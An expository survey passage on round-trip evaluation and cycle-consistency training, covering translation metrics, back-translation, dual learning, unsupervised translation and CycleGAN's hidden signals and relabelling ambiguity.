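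*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes another explanation for the old results. Statistical translation systems, the dominant kind before neural networks, looked up phrases in a table learned from parallel text. When a word was missing from the table, they often copied it into the output. Copying usually lowers the score of the forward translation, but the word comes back unchanged after the return translation. In one example, a system leaves "Biotech" in English and recovers it exactly. A better system translates it as "Biotechnologie", gets back "Biotechnology", and receives a lower round-trip score for the mismatch.

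To test this, they trained several versions of the statistical system Moses to translate between English and German, Czech or French. The versions differed in how many phrases the system kept in its phrase table. They ran each version twice, once copying unknown words into the output and once dropping them. With copying, the correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 in every translation direction. Without copying, it was between 0.99 and 1.00.

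The experiment shows that copying can reverse the relationship, but probably exaggerates the effect. The size of the phrase table also determines how many words are unknown, so versions that differ mainly in table size will differ mainly in how much they copy. Rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the systems, were much weaker, ranging from 0.20 to 1.00 without copying. Somers found almost no correlation in BLEU, rather than a strongly negative one, so copying may explain only part of his result.

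### How well round trips predict neural translation

Zhuo and colleagues found that, when translating between German and English, a neural model copied about 9 percent of the words in a sentence, mostly names, while a statistical system copied 17 to 21 percent. They then tested two multilingual neural models on 380 language pairs, using BLEU and three other measures.

The correlation between round-trip and forward scores depended on the starting language. A test of an English-to-German translator can start with English text, so that the German is the unseen intermediate, or with German text that is translated into English and then back into German by the translator under test. Correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 when round trips started from the source language (English in this example) and from 0.88 to 0.96 when they started from the target language. Starting from the target language probably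 works better because it compares the tested translator's own output with real text in that language.

These correlations compare one model's scores across many language pairs, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty between pairs. Someone choosing a translation system needs to compare systems on the same pair. To do this, Zhuo and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts forward scores from round-trip scores, and used it to rank five systems on the news texts of WMT 2020, an annual translation competition. Over ten translation directions, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.58 when the formula used source-language text, 0.86 when it used target-language text and 0.87 when it used both. On biomedical texts, the average using both was only 0.50, and the correlation for English to Chinese was 0.02.

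In all of these tests, the actual score was an automatic comparison with a human translation. Zhuo and colleagues also tried to predict human ratings of individual sentences. Round-trip scores alone had a correlation with these ratings of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. An existing model that rates translations without a reference translation reached 0.47 and 0.64, and adding the round-trip scores raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67. Zhuo and colleagues advised checking the method on a small set of human translations before relying on it for a new language.

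### Benchmarks in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 use round trips to compare language models. Round trips need no reference translations, and the judge only has to compare two English texts. To judge a one-way translation, it would have to know the other language at least as well as the models under test.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and back into English. A judge model deducted 1, 5 or 25 points for each error, depending on severity, and a text passed if it kept at least 80 points. Translations by the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97 percent of the time on chains of well-resourced languages. On chains that included languages such as Quechua and Hausa, its translations passed 59 percent of the time and the next-best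 model's passed 32 percent.

On simpler round trips through one language at a time, pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The comparison covered only six configurations (three models, each with and without a reasoning mode), so this correlation means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent configurations. LMArena users also vote on answers to all kinds of requests, so the ratings measure translation quality only indirectly.

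To address the classic objections, Skorobogat and colleagues also ran 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and similar difficulties through the same chains. The models ranked much as before. Strong models often translated an awkward literal translation back into English without repairing it, and Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that the objections largely don't apply to round trips with such models. But "tit for tat" came back from Babelfish intact because the service translated a literal rendering literally back. Agreement between two sets of round-trip scores also cannot show that either set measures the quality of the intermediate translations.

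*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had each of 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Three smaller language models acted as judges and scored how much of the meaning survived. On the harder half of the sentences, models averaged between 0.40 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. The judges' mean scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists on a sample of 300 round trips. The linguists saw only the English texts, so this agreement supports the scoring of the English but leaves the intermediate translations unchecked. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out, and that a low score does not show which direction failed.

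The evidence is mixed on whether back-translation helps find errors in individual translations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a test on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. If reviewers could check only a fifth of the passages, choosing them by back-translation would find 139 major errors. Choosing them by a simpler score, which combined the novelty of the source passage with a comparison between rival translations, would find 147. *INVAR-Agri* also reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. Back-translation made 52 users more confident without improving their translations, but it helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction.

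### From a measure to a training target

Even a high correlation holds only for the kinds of systems in the sample. Suppose a round-trip score is the sum of true quality and a bonus from copying, matching errors and private codes. Among systems not trained on the score, quality and the bonus might vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 3 points. The score then correlates with quality at 10/√(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96.

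Training on the score rewards a point of bonus as much as a point of quality. If the trained systems have a standard deviation of 3 points in quality and 10 in the bonus, the correlation between score and quality falls to 3/√(3² + 10²) ≈ 0.29, although the test is the same. When increasing the bonus lowers quality, as it often does with copying, the correlation can become negative.

The bonus is usually small in ordinary neural systems because developers train both directions on parallel text. An English-to-French translator and a French-to-English translator each learn from real French, so their training doesn't push them toward a private code. If developers train the two together on the round trip alone, the training no longer ties the intermediate text to real French.

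Zhuo and colleagues showed how easily copying can upset a ranking. They added statistical systems that copied unknown words to a group of neural systems, then predicted everyone's forward scores from round trips in four translation directions. They also tried a cross-check, in which every system in the group translated each output back and they averaged the results. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual forward scores:

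| Systems in the comparison | Same system translates back | All systems translate back |
|---|---|---|
| Five neural | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Five neural and one copying | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Five neural and two copying | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The cross-check identified the copying systems every time. It should also expose a private code, because the other systems could not decode it. It may be less reliable against a system that returns its input unchanged, since any translator into English might leave an English sentence as it is.

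These systems were designed to copy, not trained to maximise a round-trip score. The experiment therefore shows that the score would reward copying, but not that training on the score would produce it. When Attia and Fikri did train on such a score, the evidence that their translations had improved came from comparison with human references, not from the rise in reward.

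## Back-translation and dual learning: the round trip as a training signal

Neural translators usually need millions of sentence pairs, but many languages have far more monolingual text than translated text. From 2015 on, researchers used round trips to turn monolingual text into training data. Back-translation, the first of these methods, trains only one of the two translation models in the round trip. Dual learning, introduced in 2016, trains both models on how well the round trip recovers the original sentence. In 2017, two groups trained translators without parallel text. All of this work measured translation quality in BLEU, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

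### Real targets, synthetic inputs

Suppose a developer wants an English-to-German translator and has some parallel text and a lot of untranslated German text. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) first trained a German-to-English translator on the parallel text and used it to translate 3.6 million German news sentences into English. They then trained the English-to-German translator on the human-made pairs together with these new pairs, using the machine-made English as input and the original German as the target. This raised the English-to-German score on news from 22.8 to 25.7. The same method raised the German-to-English score from 26.7 to 30.4.

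In this round trip, the German-to-English translator is the forward map and stays fixed. The English-to-German translator is the backward map, which learns to recover the real German. Since the forward map doesn't change, the two models cannot jointly learn a private code.

Errors in the synthetic English also do limited harm, because the translator never learns to write them. Sennrich and colleagues therefore expected back-translation to be more robust than self-training, in which a model's own output is the target. To test the effect of quality, they made the synthetic English with three different systems. The best scored 6 points higher than the worst, but the English-to-German translators trained on their output differed by only 0.6 points.

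The synthetic input must carry information about the target. When Sennrich and colleagues paired German sentences with an empty dummy input, the gain was only about 0.4 points. They couldn't raise the share of such pairs much, because with too many the network unlearned its dependence on the source sentence. This is a form of collapse in which the model writes plausible German regardless of the English input.

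### Dual learning

In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) also trained the map that produces the intermediate. For an English sentence s, one round of their algorithm works as follows:

1. The English-to-French translator proposes two likely translations.
2. A fixed French language model gives each translation z a reward r₁, the log-probability of z as a French sentence.
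3. The French-to-English translator gives z a second reward, r₂ = log P(s|z), the log-probability of recovering s.
4. The total reward is r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂.
5. The English-to-French translator changes in the direction r∇log P(z|s), averaged over the two translations, which favours the one with the higher reward. The French-to-English translator changes in the direction (1 − α)∇log P(s|z).

The algorithm then repeats the process starting from a French sentence. Updating the French-to-English translator in step 5 is ordinary back-translation. The other update is new because it rewards translations that are easy to translate back.

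The language model is an anchor, but it doesn't take the English sentence as input, so it can only measure whether z is natural French. Xia and colleagues also set α to 0.005, which gave the reconstruction reward 199 times the weight of the language model reward. The warm start probably did more to keep the translations correct. Both translators first trained on parallel text, either 12 million sentence pairs or a random tenth of them. At the start of dual learning, half of each batch was still parallel text, and this share fell gradually to zero.

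The first two columns of scores compare translations with human references, and the last two compare recovered sentences with the originals:

| Training | English to French | French to English | English round trip | French round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million pairs | 25.32 | 22.27 | 28.28 | 32.63 |
| with back-translation | 25.63 | 23.24 | 30.07 | 34.54 |
| with dual learning | 28.73 | 27.50 | 48.94 | 50.38 |
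| 12 million pairs | 29.92 | 27.49 | 39.92 | 45.05 |
| with back-translation | 30.40 | 27.66 | 38.15 | 45.41 |
| with dual learning | 32.06 | 29.78 | 51.84 | 54.65 |

Dual learning with a tenth of the parallel text matched the French-to-English score of an ordinary translator trained on all of it. Round-trip scores rose by 18 to 21 points, but the translations themselves improved by only 3 to 5. The round trip also ranked some systems wrongly. Dual learning with 1.2 million pairs scored 9 points higher on the English-French-English round trip than ordinary training with 12 million, although its French translations were 1.2 points worse.

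Some of the extra recovery of the source sentence may be harmless. Before dual learning, "The majority of the growth" became "La plus grande partie de la croissance" and came back as "Most of the growth". Afterwards it became "La majorité de la croissance" and came back as "The majority of growth". Both French versions are acceptable, but the second is easier to translate back because it stays closer to the English wording.

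### What the dual learning theorem assumes

In *Dual Learning*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that this kind of training improves translation. They treat sentences with the same meaning as equivalent, so a round trip succeeds if it recovers the meaning. Let p be the probability that the forward translation is right, and q the probability that the backward translator is right about the sentence it receives. If both are wrong, the second error undoes the first with probability δ. Assuming for simplicity that errors in the two directions are independent, every sentence falls into one of three groups before dual learning:

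- a share pq comes back through a correct intermediate;
- a share δ(1 − p)(1 − q) comes back through a wrong one;
- the remaining share, U, does not come back.

Training then tries to recover the sentences in U. A fraction α of them comes back through a correct translation and a fraction β through a wrong one, while a fraction γ still fails. The theorem gives the accuracy after training as

pq + αU.

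Whether this is an improvement depends on α. Zhao and colleagues offer the hypothesis that α and β stand in the same ratio as the first two groups did before training. If γ is also zero, accuracy becomes

pq / [pq + δ(1 − p)(1 − q)],

which is higher than p whenever q exceeds δ/(1 + δ). For p = q = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, accuracy would jump from 70 to 98 percent.

The stated assumption is that every sentence recovered before training is still recovered afterwards. The proof also assumes that correct translations of these sentences remain correct. Suppose training replaces a perfect dictionary with a consistent but wrong one. Every word is recovered both before and after training, so the stated assumption holds and the formula gives an accuracy of 100 percent, but the true accuracy is zero. The missing condition is plausible when training continues on parallel text, as it does in the procedure that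 Zhao and colleagues analyse. In that case, the parallel text rather than the recovery assumption rules out relabelling. The formula also leaves out correct translations from which the backward translator fails to recover the original sentence.

Zhao and colleagues estimated these quantities for English and German, counting a sentence as correct if its BLEU score exceeded 10 or, in a stricter version, 20. Their stated assumption held well, since 93 to 97 percent of the sentences recovered before training were still recovered afterwards. The results fit the hypothesis about α and β less well. Of the sentences not recovered before training, 30 percent were recovered afterwards through a correct translation and 28 percent through a wrong one, measured from English to German at the lower threshold. The two translators were correct on 65 and 73 percent of ordinary test sentences. If their errors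 were independent, the hypothesis would imply that the first recovery rate was at least five times the second, even if δ were 1, but the two rates were about equal.

Across both directions and both thresholds, 43 to 54 percent of the newly recovered sentences had a wrong intermediate translation. The true share may be lower because BLEU penalises paraphrases, but these results give little support to the paper's view that consistent errors are rare.

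Dual learning improved translation in these experiments, although the theorem doesn't explain why. The English-to-German score rose from 29.79 to 32.18, compared with 30.43 for back-translation, and the German-to-English score rose from 34.15 to 38.06, compared with 37.17 for back-translation.

Zhao and colleagues also extended the loop to a third language, so that an English sentence might pass through French and Spanish before returning to English. This makes a wrong correspondence between English and French harder to sustain, because the Spanish translation models would also have to undo it. With 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair, ordinary dual learning added 1.93 points on average and the longer loop added another 1.45. The third language also added new parallel text, so it is unclear how much of the extra gain came from fewer consistent errors.

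### Where alternating back-translation comes to rest

Developers can repeat back-translation in both directions, with each translation model generating synthetic inputs to train the other. The derivation below shows where this process stops for single words and an idealised learner. It is not an experimental finding or a theorem from the translation papers.

Let p(x) and q(y) now be the frequencies of words in real source and target text, F(y|x) the probability that the forward translator turns x into y, and G(x|y) the probability that the backward translator turns y into x. Assume the translators sample from these probabilities and each round of training fits the synthetic pairs exactly.

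First, F translates real source text. The pair (x, y) then occurs with frequency

J(x, y) = p(x) F(y|x).

In this joint table, the total for each source word is correct, but the total J(y) for a target word may differ from its real frequency q(y). Next, G learns from these pairs. An exact fit gives G(x|y) = J(x, y) / J(y). When G translates real target text, the new table is

q(y) G(x|y) = J(x, y) · q(y) / J(y).

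So the whole round multiplies each target word's column by one number, which gives the column its correct total. Training F on the new pairs does the same to the rows. Statisticians call this procedure iterative proportional fitting and have long used it to adjust survey tables to known totals. Each half-step corrects one set of totals and may disturb the other, but *Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves that the alternation converges.

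If both sets of totals are already correct, every multiplier is 1 and the table doesn't change. So any joint table with the right word frequencies is a fixed point, even one that is mostly wrong.

The starting table determines which final table the process reaches. For two words in each language, the odds ratio is the product of the two correct entries divided by the product of the two wrong ones. Multiplying a row or a column by a constant changes both products by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method* (2023) gives this argument for tables of population data, and adds that, among tables with the required totals, the final table is the closest to the starting table in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

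Take "cat" and "dog" with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, and "chat" and "chien" with the same frequencies. At the start, F translates "cat" correctly 70 percent of the time and "dog" 60 percent of the time:

| Pairs made by F | cat–chat | cat–chien | dog–chat | dog–chien | "cat" correct | "dog" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.420 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| After one round in each direction | 0.430 | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.232 | 71.7% | 58.0% |
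| In the limit | 0.431 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.231 | 71.9% | 57.8% |

The odds ratio is 3.5 in every row. The process ends near 0.72 and 0.58, and the share of running text translated correctly has risen only from 66.0 to 66.2 percent. Training stops even though a round trip recovers the original word only 56 percent of the time, because each step improves only the map that does the recovering. Unlike the first update in dual learning, these steps don't reward F for producing words that are easy to translate back.

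If F starts with the opposite leaning, translating "cat" correctly 30 percent of the time and "dog" 40 percent, it ends at 49 and 23 percent. The unequal word frequencies rule out a complete swap but do not correct the leaning. If F's output does not depend on its input at all, the odds ratio stays at 1, and both translators end up producing words at the right frequencies regardless of the input.

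The outcome is very different if each translator always picks its most likely word. From the first starting point, F translates every "cat" as "chat" and every "dog" as "chien", G learns the matching dictionary, and all translations are correct after one round. If F starts with the opposite leaning, the pair settles on the swapped dictionary with the same certainty. If "chat" is F's most likely translation for both source words, F outputs only "chat" and the distinction between them is lost immediately.

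Word frequencies no longer help either. With the swapped dictionary, "chien" makes up 60 percent of the synthetic text but only 40 percent of real text. G doesn't correct this because it learns only which source word belongs to "chien", not how often "chien" should occur. All six dictionaries of the three-word language are fixed points here. Sampling would not move training away from them, since a pair with zero probability stays at zero no matter how many times it is multiplied.

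Real systems are closer to the second version, because they usually translate with the most likely output or a short list of likely outputs. Unlike in both versions, a real network shares its parameters across all words and contexts, so what it learns from one sentence can change its translation of another, and may correct an initial leaning that repetition alone would preserve.

### Published parallels

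*Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep* (Cotterell and Kreutzer, 2018) is the closest analysis in the translation literature. It treats each real target sentence as the translation of a hidden source sentence. Wake-sleep, an algorithm from 1995, alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, a reverse translator guesses the sources of real target sentences, and the main translator trains on the resulting pairs. In the sleep phase, the reverse translator trains on translations made by the main translator. Ordinary back-translation is a single round of this process, using the most likely guess instead of a sampled one.

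Cotterell and Kreutzer ran three rounds, starting from translators trained on parallel text, but did not work out the fixed points. On English-to-German translations of TED talks, scores rose from 24.38 to 25.58, 26.73 and then 27.20. The talks differed from the original training text, so the synthetic pairs also helped the translators adapt to a new kind of language. On news, where there was less to adapt to, the third round lowered the score in three of four translation directions, for example from 22.33 to 21.72.

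The link to proportional fitting appears in work on image generation. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge with Applications to Score-Based Generative Modeling* (2021) uses one random process to turn images into noise and another to turn noise into images. Each in turn learns to reverse the other, starting from the correct distribution at its own end, and the paper identifies this alternation as iterative proportional fitting. In *Diffusion & Adversarial Schrödinger Bridges via Iterative Proportional Markovian Fitting* (2024), Kholkin, Ksenofontov and colleagues found a close connection between the same procedure and a method for translating between unpaired sets of images. In this field, the result is meant to depend on the starting process. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), every step keeps that process and multiplies it by one factor for each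 end. Designers therefore choose a starting process that already pairs inputs and outputs sensibly.

### Translation without parallel text

Unsupervised translation also depends heavily on its starting point, since it has no sentence pairs to correct a bad one. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) argued that back-translation from a randomly initialized network would fail because its first translations would be meaningless. The system would learn to ignore its input and model only the target language, which is the case with an odds ratio of 1.

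They began instead with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. They learned the vectors separately for each language and then aligned the two sets, starting from the numerals the languages share. Lample and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary that another method had extracted from monolingual text. It was about 84 percent accurate for French and English and 77 percent for German and English.

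Both systems used one encoder for both languages. They were trained to reconstruct sentences within each language and to recover sentences from the system's own translations of them. A system could do the first task by simply copying its input, so both groups corrupted the input, as in a denoising autoencoder. For a sentence of N words, Artetxe and colleagues made N/2 random swaps of neighbouring words. Lample and colleagues dropped each word with a probability of 10 percent and moved the others by up to three places. They also trained a second network to guess a sentence's language from its encoding, and trained the encoder to prevent this.

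Lample and colleagues then removed one component at a time. These are the English-to-French scores on short image captions after the first round of training:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Complete | 27.48 |
| Without back-translation | 25.44 |
| Without pretrained word vectors | 25.29 |
| Without reconstruction within a language | 24.32 |
| Without the language-guessing network | 24.12 |
| Without damaged inputs | 16.76 |
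| Without back-translation or pretrained vectors | 8.78 |

Training on undamaged inputs hurt results more than any other single change, because the model mostly copied what it read. Removing either back-translation or the pretrained vectors had a small effect, but removing both was disastrous. The first back-translations came from the word-by-word dictionary, so either component gave the system some initial link between the languages, and without that link training had little to build on.

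Artetxe and colleagues found that back-translation contributed more. On French-to-English news, word-by-word substitution scored 9.98. Their system scored 7.28 when trained only to reconstruct damaged sentences, and 15.56 when back-translation was added. News sentences are longer and more varied than captions, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Repeating the process also helped. After three rounds, Lample and colleagues' model scored 32.76 on English-to-French captions, while the same network trained on parallel captions scored 56.83. On news, the scores were 15.05 and 27.97.

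To decide when to stop training without sentence pairs, Lample and colleagues used the round-trip BLEU score. Its rank correlation with true translation quality was 0.95 for this purpose and 0.75 for choosing between settings. The settings it selected sometimes scored 1 or 2 points lower than those chosen with 500 sentence pairs. The score was probably this reliable because training did not optimise it directly. They froze the translator that produced the intermediate text while the other learned, so training did not reward outputs for being easy to translate back.

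### Copied words and wrong numbers

Unsupervised systems still confused words that occur in similar contexts. The system of Artetxe and colleagues translated "octobre" as "May" and changed 1,073 deaths to 1,064. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) found that their model translated the German headline "Vier Karten" ("four maps") as "Eight things". The model had learned from monolingual text that a number belonged in this position, but "four" and "eight" fit the same contexts, so nothing linked "Vier" more closely to either. Kim and colleagues concluded that back-translation couldn't teach the model the difference. These errors are relabelling in a working translator. In the terms of the derivation, the odds ratio starts close to 1, and choosing the most likely word turns a slight preference into a fixed error.

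Kim and colleagues compared unsupervised training with two alternatives, parallel text alone and parallel text plus back-translation. For translation into English, the scores were:

| From | Unsupervised | Parallel text | Parallel text and back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.8 | 39.5 | 43.6 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 29.1 | 30.8 |
| Chinese | 1.5 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Kazakh | 2.0 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
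| Gujarati | 0.6 | 9.9 | 14.2 |

Unsupervised training worked best for German, which has so much parallel text that the method is unnecessary. Even for German, 50,000 sentence pairs with back-translation were enough to beat unsupervised training on 100 million sentences in each language.

More monolingual text did not close the gap, and mismatched text widened it. When Kim and colleagues kept English news but replaced German news with political documents, the German-to-English score fell from 23.3 to 11.5. From English to Chinese, 1.7 million web news sentences from similar years gave a score of 15.1, while 28.6 million Chinese sentences from older newspapers gave 1.9. Unsupervised training relies on words and contexts having similar frequencies in both languages. If the two collections cover different topics, those frequencies differ and lead to wrong pairings.

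The quality of the starting model mattered most. Kim and colleagues pretrained one language model on 10,000 sentences and another on 20 million, then trained both to translate, using varying amounts of text. The model pretrained on 10,000 sentences never became a reasonable translator, however much text it was then trained on. The other reached a score of 20 with only 100,000 sentences in the second stage.

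Copying also persisted despite the damaged inputs. The worst systems returned whole Chinese phrases unchanged, and the best German system still left "Besichtigung" (viewing) in its English output. Part of the cause was a label that identified the input language to the encoder. The decoder could pick up this information and produce output in the same language. Removing the label raised the Russian-to-English score from 4.3 to 11.9.

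To isolate the problem, Kim and colleagues built two toy languages, one made of single lower-case letters and the other of single capitals, so that a correct translator changes the case while one that copies its input does not. They trained small networks ten times with each letter and its capital starting from the same vector, and ten times with the two starting from separate vectors. All ten runs with shared vectors learned to change the case, but only two with separate vectors did, even though the reconstruction loss fell to zero in all twenty runs.

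## Cycle consistency between unpaired images: hidden codes and proofs of ambiguity

Zhu and colleagues used a method called CycleGAN to turn horses into zebras and aerial photographs into street maps. Other researchers soon used it to convert one kind of medical scan into another. CycleGAN turned out to hide information in its images that people can't see. Many wrong correspondences also satisfy its objective, and later proofs describe all of them.

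### What each part of the objective was meant to exclude

CycleGAN trains four networks. F turns images from collection X into images that should belong to collection Y, and G does the reverse. A discriminator D_Y estimates the probability that an image is a real member of Y and not an output of F, and D_X does the same for X. The objective is

L = L_adv(F, D_Y) + L_adv(G, D_X) + λ L_cyc,

where

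L_adv(F, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(F(x)))],

L_cyc = E[‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁].

Training adjusts the discriminators to raise the adversarial terms L_adv and adjusts F and G to lower the whole sum. Zhu and colleagues gave the cycle loss L_cyc a weight λ of 10.

The adversarial terms prevent copying, because a horse returned unchanged doesn't pass for a zebra, but they don't tie an output to its input. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network could match the inputs to target images in any random order and still produce the right distribution. They added the cycle loss to narrow the choice. It penalises collapse, where different inputs give the same output, but any one-to-one shuffle still satisfies the loss, as with the wrong dictionaries.

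They tested the terms separately on street scenes for which people had labelled every pixel as road, building, tree and so on. The networks had to produce the labels from the photograph. The last column measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes:

| Training | Pixels labelled correctly | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle loss alone | 10% | 0.02 |
| Adversarial terms alone | 53% | 0.07 |
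| Both | 58% | 0.16 |
| Supervised training on pairs | 85% | 0.32 |

The network trained with the adversarial terms alone collapsed, but it still got 53 percent of the pixels right, probably because street scenes have similar layouts. Applying the cycle loss in only one direction often made training unstable and caused collapse too.

The full objective still allowed errors. The network sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and Zhu and colleagues thought fixing this might require some supervision. It also turned Monet's daytime paintings into sunset photographs. To preserve colours, Zhu and colleagues added an identity loss, which penalises F for changing an image that already belongs to Y, and G for changing one that already belongs to X.

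### Details that the map does not show

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions were close to the originals even for aerial photographs and maps, although a map contains much less detail than a photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) investigated why in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs that were not in the training set.

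In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G restored the dots precisely. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with other collections of images. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked uniform. A real map treated the same way did not show this extra signal.

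To characterise the signal, they added random noise to the generated map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed. They varied the strength of the noise and how smoothly it varied from pixel to pixel:

- Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is practically invisible, already caused nearly the largest change they observed.
- Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect.
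- Saving the map as a JPEG file, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variations in the map, not in the streets and blocks that a person sees.

Chu and colleagues also tested how the code combined several details. They pasted a tree at one of two places on a grass field in the photograph and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G reconstructed a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts, which suggests that small signals add up almost independently. Each change spread far beyond the tree's position, but G could still restore the tree after they removed the part of the change far from it. The same signal did not always produce a tree when they added it to the map of a different place.

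### Why a faint signal lowers the loss

Suppose that half of all roofs are white, with brightness 1, and half are black, with brightness 0, while real maps draw every roof in the same grey. If F also draws every roof in that grey, the map doesn't show which roofs were white, and G's average error on roof pixels is 0.5 whatever brightness it outputs. If F instead draws white roofs 1/256 brighter than black ones, G can learn to amplify the difference and reduce the error to zero. The discriminator could penalise this only by detecting a brightness change of 0.4 percent. The signal also adds almost no error to a round trip that starts from a real map, because the returned map differs from the original only by that signal.

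Such a signal can carry enough information for a compressed photograph with the same dimensions as the map. In a map of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, raising each value by one level, lowering it by one level or leaving it unchanged can encode at most 256 × 256 × 3 × log₂ 3 ≈ 312,000 bits, or about 39 kilobytes.

Chu and colleagues compared the signal to an adversarial example, an input with a tiny change that makes a network produce a badly wrong output. An attacker who wants G to output a chosen photograph x* searches for

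y* = argmin over y of ‖G(y) − x*‖.

Starting from almost any map, this search found a change too small to see that made G turn the map into the chosen photograph. The cycle loss has almost the same form, with F producing y and the original photograph as the target. Training F on this loss is therefore like training a network to attack G. Normally the attacked network resists or stays fixed, but here G is also trained to lower the same loss. Consistent with this, successful attacks needed smaller changes as training progressed.

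The effect can occur even when the two collections contain the same information. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) also found signs of a hidden signal when translating videos of one computer-generated actor into videos of another performing the same actions, where every frame has an exact counterpart.

### Every rotation of a circle

A hidden signal makes the reconstruction better than the visible content of the translation would allow. Relabelling is a separate problem that remains even if both collections contain the same amount of information and F hides nothing.

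Suppose that each collection consists of points spread evenly around a circle, and that the correct translation of a point is the point at the same angle. Now let F turn every point by an angle a, and let G turn it back:

F(θ) = θ + a, G(θ) = θ − a.

The round trip gives θ + a − a = θ, so the cycle loss is zero. The translated points are still evenly spread, so even a perfect discriminator can do no better than chance. Both losses are therefore at their minimum for every value of a, including 180 degrees, which sends each point to the opposite side of the circle. Reflections of the circle also minimize both losses.

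The problem remains when the data are uneven. If the points cluster on one side, an ordinary rotation moves the cluster, which a discriminator can detect. But moving every point forward past 10 percent of the data leaves the distribution unchanged, although it stretches some arcs and compresses others. There are still infinitely many wrong solutions, though they are more complicated than rotations.

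### The set of exact solutions

Moriakov and colleagues turned this into a general result. They call an invertible map φ from X to itself an automorphism if it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as rotations do for evenly spaced points on a circle. For pairs of maps with zero CycleGAN loss, they proved two statements:

1. If F and G have zero loss, then so does the pair that first applies φ and then F on the way out, and first G and then φ⁻¹ on the way back.
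2. If F and G have zero loss and so do F′ and G′, exactly one automorphism turns the first pair into the second.

The first statement repeats the relabelling argument, restricted to changes that the discriminators can't detect. For the second, the automorphism is φ(x) = G(F′(x)). Then F(φ(x)) = F(G(F′(x))) = F′(x), because F undoes G.

Therefore, if a perfect solution exists, there are exactly as many perfect solutions as automorphisms. Applying the automorphisms to any one solution gives all the others, and the loss does not identify which is correct. Some automorphisms are too irregular for a network to learn, but Moriakov and colleagues also proved that smooth ones exist if the images are a smooth, invertible function of a Gaussian code. Each rotation of the code then gives a smooth automorphism of the images.

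This helps explain why their network learned to permute handwritten digits. If a network represents the digit separately from the handwriting style, each permutation of the ten digits is approximately an automorphism. Their network also had no direct connections from the early layers to the late ones. Such connections would have made it easier to leave a digit unchanged.

They also studied a penalty with weight w on the distance between each image and its own translation. It differs from the identity loss of Zhu and colleagues, which applies only to images that already belong to the target collection. Let L_w be the CycleGAN loss with this penalty, and let C be a limit on how much φ⁻¹ can stretch distances. Adding φ to a pair of maps then changes the loss from L_w to at most

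max(C, 1) · L_w + 2w · E[‖φ(x) − x‖].

A relabelling that moves images only slightly therefore incurs only a small penalty. When the two collections look very different, w also has to be small, because the penalty counts against correct translations too.

Moriakov and colleagues tested this on two types of brain scan, using left-right mirroring as the likely automorphism. They compared the network's translations with mirrored copies. Without the penalty, the loss was 0.83 for the translations and 1.01 for the mirrored copies. With a penalty weight of 10, the gap widened to 0.46 and 2.31. The translations hardly improved, from 23.8 to 24.6 decibels on a measure of similarity to the true scan, while the mirrored copies scored about 15.5 with and without the penalty. The network had thus learned the correct orientation even when the loss was only slightly lower for it. Moriakov and colleagues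 suspected that the architecture was responsible, and advised against using CycleGAN for critical medical tasks when the two types of image differ substantially.

### Simplicity as an explanation

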